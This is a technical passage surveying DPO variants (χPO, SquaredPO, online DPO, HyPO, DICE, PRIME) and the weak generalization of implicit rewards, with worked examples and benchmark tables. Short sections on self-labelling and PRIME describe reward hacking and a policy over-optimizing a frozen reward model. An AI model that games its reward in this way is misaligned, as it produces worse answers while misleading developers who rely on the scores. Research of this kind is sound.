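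They also prove that no method can have this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, including circular ones, if the goal is a policy that no other policy beats. Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption, as IPO does, therefore weakens the statistical guarantees that are possible.

An earlier counterexample, with two possible reward functions and rare responses that the data may never contain, illustrates the benefit of χPO. With $n = 10$, the common response has a reference probability of 0.50 and a reward of ½, two rare ones have 0.05 each, and a worthless one has the remaining 0.40. Suppose the data contain neither rare response and the method selects the wrong reward function, which gives 1 to the worthless rare response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal DPO policy for that function gives this response a probability of 94% and the common one 6%. The χPO policy gives the same rare response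 26% and the common one 72%. The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. Under DPO, every response that appears in the data has become less likely because of the restricted set of reward functions alone, without any similar texts, conflicting gradients or optimizer effects.

### χPO in training

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the forum-post summaries and had GPT-4o judge the results. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

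| $\beta$ | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

After one epoch at the usual $\beta$, the difference was within the noise. χPO did better with longer training or a smaller $\beta$, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference model. It still over-optimized at $\beta = 0.05$, where its win rate fell by more than eight points between the first and fourth epochs.

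Comparing χPO and DPO at equal $\beta$ is not quite fair, because at the start of training $z = 1$ and the slope of $\phi$ is twice that of the logarithm, so χPO begins like DPO with $\beta$ doubled. This cannot explain the results, since after four epochs χPO with $\beta = 0.005$ beat DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ by almost 14 points. The more serious limitations are that the experiment used a small model and only one task.

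### A penalty meant to resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ask which functions $f$ could prevent chosen responses from losing probability. They state two conditions. A function is "DPO-inducing" if the derivation works, which for well-behaved functions means that $f'(z)$ falls to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero. It is "displacement-resistant" if $f$ has its minimum at $z = 1$ or above. Their method, SquaredPO, uses $f(z) = \tfrac12(\log z)^2$, which satisfies both and replaces DPO's $\log z$ with

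$$f'(z) = \frac{\log z}{z}$$

The second condition comes from a related problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so moving probability to an unseen response adds no penalty. Pipano and colleagues prove that the solution of this problem leads to the same loss as that of the full RLHF problem. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every seen one, the best policy keeps the probability ratio of each seen response at or below the value where $f$ is smallest. For $f(z) = z\log z$, the function behind DPO, that value is $1/e$, so seen responses keep at most 37% of their reference probability. The limit is 57% for χPO and 100% for SquaredPO.

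A weakness of this argument is that the limit depends on how the penalty is written. Replacing $z\log z$ with $f(z) = z\log z - z + 1$ leaves the KL divergence unchanged, because $z$ averages one over the reference model's responses. It also leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because $f'$ shifts by a constant that cancels between the two responses. But the minimum is now at $z = 1$, so by this definition DPO already uses a displacement-resistant function. Adding a positive multiple of $z - 1$ to SquaredPO's function has the opposite effect, moving the minimum below one without changing the loss. The condition therefore describes the related problem and cannot by itself be used to tell whether a loss causes displacement. Pipano and colleagues also say they have not shown that the condition is sufficient.

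The two-policy example confirms this. With $\beta$ left out, SquaredPO gives policy 1 a gap of 1.69 and policy 2 a gap of 19.7, so its loss strongly favours policy 2, which moves probability away from the chosen response. Policy 2 cuts B to a third of its reference probability, which lowers B's reward to −3.3, but it also cuts A to a tenth, which lowers A's reward to −23.

### How far each loss has to move the policy

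If SquaredPO protects the chosen response, it must do so by making training stop sooner. Suppose training raises the chosen response's log-ratio and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. The table shows how large that amount must be for the gap to reach 5 and the loss to fall to 0.007 at $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the SquaredPO experiments.

| Loss | Change in each log-ratio |
|---|---|
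| DPO | 250 |
| χPO | 6.2 |
| SquaredPO | 4.7 |

Under SquaredPO, nearly all of the gap comes from the rejected response. The function $(\log z)/z$ peaks at 0.37 when $z = e$, so a chosen response starts to lose reward once it is more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the loss then pushes its probability back down. The push against the rejected response first grows as that response becomes less likely, then collapses to below 1% of its initial strength once the log-ratio reaches about −5.5. In a 100-token response, the log-ratio reaches that point when the probability of each token has fallen by about 5%. Because the push fades so early, probability has little time to drift elsewhere, but the model also has little time to learn.

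Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on forum-post summaries, updating only a small adapter, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoided the decline, and χPO again declined far less than DPO. But an untrained copy of the model would score 50%, so SquaredPO's stable 51% is better evidence that training did no harm than that it improved the summaries. On AlpacaEval 2.0 after one epoch, all three methods had length-corrected win rates between 29.2% and 29.6%. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so a smaller $\beta$ might let it learn more.

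SquaredPO reduced displacement. Chosen responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in every one of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

Pipano and colleagues attribute the recovery to an effective $\beta$ that grows when a chosen response becomes less likely. This is plausible because $(\log z)/z$ is $\log z$ with a coefficient of $1/z$, so a chosen response that has lost probability gets a stronger upward push. But the rejected response's coefficient also grows as that response loses probability, and usually faster. The experiments do not separate this mechanism from the effect of ending training early. A useful control would be to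 stop DPO when its policy has moved as far from the reference model as SquaredPO's.

### Margins scaled by uncertainty

A reward model is one source of information about how large a gap should be, and the strength of annotators' preferences is another. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use that strength to set a margin $m$, and divide by a scale $q(x)$ that varies with the prompt:

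$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta\rho_\theta(y_r) - m}{q(x)}\right)\right]$$

A large $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap exceeds the margin, which suits prompts with unreliable judgements. A small network predicts $q$, between ½ and 2, from the errors of five auxiliary models on prompts they did not train on. The best-performing version also divides each log-ratio by the response's length.

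With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this version beat DPO on 65.3% of 800 held-out prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes preference strengths, and its answers were slightly shorter. Fixing $q$ at 1 reduced this win rate to 56.6%. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rates were 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% without it and 16.4% for DPO. Each method had only one training run, and the auxiliary models require considerably more compute.

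The gains are in answer quality, which is only indirect evidence about displacement. The loss still falls as the gap grows, and it still gives policies 1 and 2 the same value when the responses are equal in length.

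## Training on new responses and scoring them

Most of the remedies so far train on a fixed set of pairs, which may never include a response that gains probability by accident. In the three-response example, policy 2 answers with C 86% of the time, although the data contain no comparison with C. If developers sample pairs of responses from policy 2, exactly one response is C in 24% of the pairs, and a judge can compare it with A or B. If C is a bad answer, the judge rejects it and the next update makes it less likely.

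### One round of online DPO

Online DPO collects such comparisons throughout training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use the following round:

1. Take a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask another language model, the annotator, which response is better. Ask in both orders and average the scores, because annotators can favour a position.
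3. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on this pair, with the SFT model as the reference.
4. Update the policy, then start again with a new prompt and the updated policy.

The sampled responses and the label also depend on the policy's parameters, but the gradient in step 4 treats them as constants.

Suppose policy 2 produces B and C, and the annotator prefers B. The log-ratios are −1.10 for B and +1.05 for C, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the reward gap is −0.22 and the loss is 0.81. Policy 2's loss on the original pair was 0.635, below the starting value of 0.693, but its loss on the new pair is above that value. If each response has its own logit, raising B's logit by 1 and lowering C's by 1 increases B's probability from 10% to 43% and reduces C's from 86% to 50%.

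Kim and colleagues prove that a response gains probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the implicit reward predicts, and loses probability if it wins fewer, provided that steps are small and responses don't influence one another. Here the implicit reward predicts that C beats B 55% of the time, so C becomes less likely if annotators prefer it only 27% of the time. A response that appears in no pair gets no correction.

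### Online and offline DPO compared

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model of its family, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as the annotator. On forum-post summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising and overtook it after step 4,000. A different model, Gemini Pro, judged these comparisons.

Human raters then compared the best online and offline models. The table gives their preferences in percent.

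| Loss and task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| DPO, helpful dialogue | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| DPO, harmless dialogue | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 |

The online and offline runs differed in their labels as well as the source of their responses. Offline DPO learned from human labels, and online DPO learned from labels by PaLM 2-L. Online DPO lost its advantage when Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with smaller annotators. Its win rate against offline DPO on summaries fell from 82% to 47% with PaLM 2-S and to 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters scored the model trained with PaLM 2-XS labels about the same as offline DPO, at 3.41 against 3.46 out of 5.

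*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) gives a further reason for caution. It attributes almost all the gains from reinforcement learning on AI feedback to using a critic stronger than the model that wrote the SFT data. Supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's own answers did better than the feedback pipelines tested in the paper. Fine-tuning PaLM 2-XS on summaries by PaLM 2-L would be a useful control for the summaries.

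Online DPO also produced longer responses, though human raters still preferred its summaries to others of similar length. When Guo and colleagues instructed the annotator in the dialogue task to favour "helpful and very short" answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. The quality score also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, just above the SFT model's 3.19.

### When new samples help most

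In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues examined which tasks benefit from fresh samples. They used artificial rewards that depended only on a response's length, so they could measure the true reward exactly. In one task, shorter responses always scored higher, but the reference model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens, and the reference model already produced responses near that length often.

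Their online version of DPO samples several responses from the current policy and ranks them with a reward model. On the first task, it learned faster than offline DPO, reached a better result, and also beat PPO. It had the same advantage when they skewed the preference data so that 95% of the responses were artificially short. On the second task, all methods did about equally well. Sampling new responses thus helped most when the best responses were ones the reference model rarely produces.

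The reward model in these tests was trained on the same preference pairs as offline DPO, so the benefit did not require new human labels. But a preference for short responses is easy to infer from a few comparisons. A reward model for helpfulness could more easily misjudge new responses.

Samples also go out of date as the policy changes. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, training on older samples lowered the gold reward for two other algorithms, REINFORCE (a basic reinforcement learning method) and supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward. In the short-response task, PPO tolerated eight updates on each sample. Supervised fine-tuning on the best of several samples improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more. PPO ignores samples whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. DPO has no such safeguard, so developers who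 reuse samples for many steps should check how far the policy has moved.

### Why one round of self-generated pairs is not enough

It takes fewer resources to sample pairs once from the starting model, label them and run ordinary DPO. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, this more than doubled DPO's win rate on HelpSteer2. But such pairs cover only what the model wrote before training, so they rarely include responses to which it gave low probability. If training later makes one of these missing responses common, the data contain no comparison that could correct it. In the refusal experiment described earlier, refusal rates fell even though the models had generated all the training pairs themselves.

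Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that pairs from the reference model are not enough even when DPO learns their rewards almost perfectly. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. The learned rewards of both are too low by the same small amount $e$. The two errors cancel in the reward gap, so the loss gives no sign of them. But each response then keeps only a fraction $e^{-e/\beta}$ of its ideal probability (the first $e$ is Euler's number), and the third response receives the rest:

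$$\pi_\theta(y_3) = 1 - \exp(-e/\beta)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives the third response 9.5% of the probability, and an error of 0.05 gives it 39%. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the reference model never produces that response. Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite. In RLHF, the KL penalty limits the best policy's divergence to at most $2R/\beta$ if the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$.

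The unseen response may also be the best one. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model represents responses by two features and can generalize from seen responses to an unseen one. The chosen response lies halfway between the rejected and unseen responses, and all three start with probability one third. Moving the policy away from the rejected response can then give it a probability of 0.02, the chosen response 0.12 and the unseen response 0.87. This displacement is an improvement if true quality also rises from the rejected response through the chosen one to the unseen one. Finding out whether it does requires a new comparison that includes the unseen response, because the original covered only the other two.

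### HyPO

Labelling new responses is expensive, so Song and colleagues propose a hybrid that samples them without labels. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the original pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\operatorname{sg}(\rho_\theta(y))\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

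Here $\operatorname{sg}$ means that the gradient treats the log-ratio as a constant. The second term has the same gradient as the KL divergence but a different value. It pushes down the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its log-ratio. Under policy 2, C has a log-ratio of +1.05 and makes up most of the samples, so the penalty lowers its probability regardless of its quality.

The table shows results on forum-post summaries, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

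| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO gave better summaries and stayed closer to the reference model. The smaller model's four-point gain is less than twice the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2.5 points. When Song and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five epochs, HyPO also limited the model's drift from the reference. PPO still achieves higher win rates on this task, but it needs a reward model and usually another network to estimate future reward.

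On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO and to 8.09 after HyPO. A larger $\beta$ would also keep DPO closer to the reference model, so comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would test HyPO's added term more strictly.

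### When the implicit reward is the judge

A model trained with DPO already assigns every response a score, so it can label its own new responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, build a new preference dataset from these scores and run DPO again. Their method, DICE, uses no outside feedback and raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 8 points for every base model they tried. *SAIL* (2026) describes the approach as particularly appealing for models that generate images, where good preference data are harder to collect.

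This arrangement makes reward hacking in the strict sense possible, because the policy and its reward no longer change together. In a second round, the first model's implicit reward stays fixed while a new policy learns to score highly on it. If that reward tracks quality on the first model's responses but optimizing it makes the answers worse, the result meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

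A short calculation shows what self-labelling does in the ideal case. Let $\pi_0$ be the SFT model and $\pi_1$ the model after the first round, with implicit reward $r_1 = \beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. Suppose this reward generates labels according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the second round uses $\pi_1$ as its reference with the same $\beta$. The best policy is then

$$\pi_2(y\mid x) \propto \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

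Apart from rescaling, the second round repeats every change the first one made, including accidental gains as well as deserved ones. If the first round made a response ten times as likely relative to another, the second does so again. An independent judge could have rejected C, but C has the highest implicit reward under policy 2, so it wins its comparisons and its probability rises from 86% to 98.5%.

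Responses with small reference probabilities have the most room to earn such rewards, as an earlier section explained. Sampling limits the damage at first, because a response can't win until the policy produces it, but each win makes that response more common in later rounds. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy and generalizes across prompts, so self-labelling can still improve answers, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest.

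Self-labelling would also reinforce the implicit reward's tendency to grow with length. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each token, set so that chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length. If every token adds 0.05 to the log-ratio, as in the earlier example, a penalty of 0.005 per token removes the advantage of longer responses at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty removes only the part of the error that varies with length.

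PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. It rewards each token with $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio, so a long solution receives feedback at every step. The reward model keeps training on the policy's newest solutions, which an automatic checker marks as right or wrong. These marks provide outside information that pure self-labelling lacks. In a comparison run, a frozen reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy over-optimized it.

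Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, directly compared the implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new prompts, using one or the other to label the new responses. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

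| Source of labels | Before DPO | After first DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Using the separate reward model as the judge added almost four points, while using the implicit reward added only one. Scores didn't decline in either run, so the experiment shows that the implicit reward gave weaker labels, but it doesn't show reward hacking in the strict sense.

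### How well the implicit reward judges unfamiliar responses

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward. Lin and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets, then measuring the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and of a separate reward model on that dataset and five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were equally accurate, with the reward model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the reward model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and by up to 7 points.

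The implicit reward also did worse when only the prompts changed, from forum posts to news articles, or when only the responses changed. The new responses came from Llama 3 8B before and after iterative DPO, a change similar to the one an online judge encounters.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject the proposed explanation that an implicit reward has a harder job because the same network must generate good responses as well as recognize them. They trained Pythia 1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward, but the model did not generate a single correct cycle.

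The proof relies on the implicit reward measuring relative change. The policy can score correct responses higher than incorrect ones by $\delta$ without raising the correct responses' total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. Correct responses that start with a probability of $10^{-12}$ can have a clearly higher reward and still almost never appear.

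Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the whole response, $r = u \cdot h$, where $u$ is a trained vector. If only $u$ changes, one training step changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar embedding, so its reward rises too. For the implicit reward, the effect also depends on which tokens match. Let $a$ be a token in the new response and $b$ one in the chosen response, and let $p$ and $q$ be the next-token distributions at those two positions. When only the unembeddings change, the inner product of the two hidden embeddings gets the coefficient

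$$\mathbf{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Suppose that at both positions the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and a third word 0.1. If the chosen response contains "Yes", the coefficient is +0.42 for another "Yes" but −0.48 for "Sure". Training on "Yes" can therefore lower the reward of a synonym, because the two words are alternatives for the same position. Likewise, training against a rejected word can raise the reward of its synonyms.

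Razin and colleagues trained four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with four agreeing responses always chosen and four disagreeing ones always rejected. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward remained perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It almost always scored the disagreeing response higher. Training used only eight responses, so the test exaggerates how much the implicit reward depends on wording.

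They repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward was more often the more accurate of the two on ordinary test responses and on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, the implicit reward did as well or better. This partly conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found the implicit reward weaker on news articles too. New wording usually puts the implicit reward at a disadvantage, though a new subject does not always do so. This matters for online training because the policy's wording keeps changing.

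Accuracy on a fixed test set can also stay the same while the reward model's confidence falls. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2026) scores the same pairs before and after a change, such as added typing errors or a different style, and compares $\sigma(\text{reward difference})$, the predicted probability that the better response is preferred. If this probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the ranking is still correct, but the model barely favors the better response. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, and a permutation test checks whether the fall could be due to chance. Developers could apply the same check to an implicit reward before using it as a judge, with paraphrases of the policy's recent responses.

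### Selecting pairs by their implicit reward gap

An unreliable judge can still help choose which existing comparisons to train on. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) computed each pair's reward gap using a Llama 3 8B model trained by iterative DPO, with its SFT version as the reference. They then used DPO to train a different model, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

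| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Training on the selected pairs matched or beat training on the full dataset, but random pairs nearly matched it too. Selection added 0.9 to 1.3 points over a random tenth of the data. The method worked best when it kept 10–15% of the pairs.

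Qi and colleagues argue that small gaps are valuable because they produce larger gradients. However, they measured the gaps with a different model from the one they trained, and in the trained model all pairs begin with equal weight. The ranking also counts large negative gaps as the smallest, so the selection includes the pairs whose labels conflict most with the first model's scores. Some of these may be hard cases worth learning, and others may be labelling errors.

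The same selection was less reliable for training separate reward models. On Skywork, models trained on the selected pairs had higher overall accuracy than models trained on random pairs (75.9% versus 71.9%) but lower accuracy on reasoning (61.4% versus 63.4%). Training on the full dataset gave 83.5% on reasoning.

These results are compatible with the weaknesses that Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues found, because Qi and colleagues kept the dataset's original labels and used the implicit reward only to decide which pairs to include. A wrong score could add an unhelpful pair to the training set, but it could not label the worse response as the chosen one, which can happen in self-labelling.
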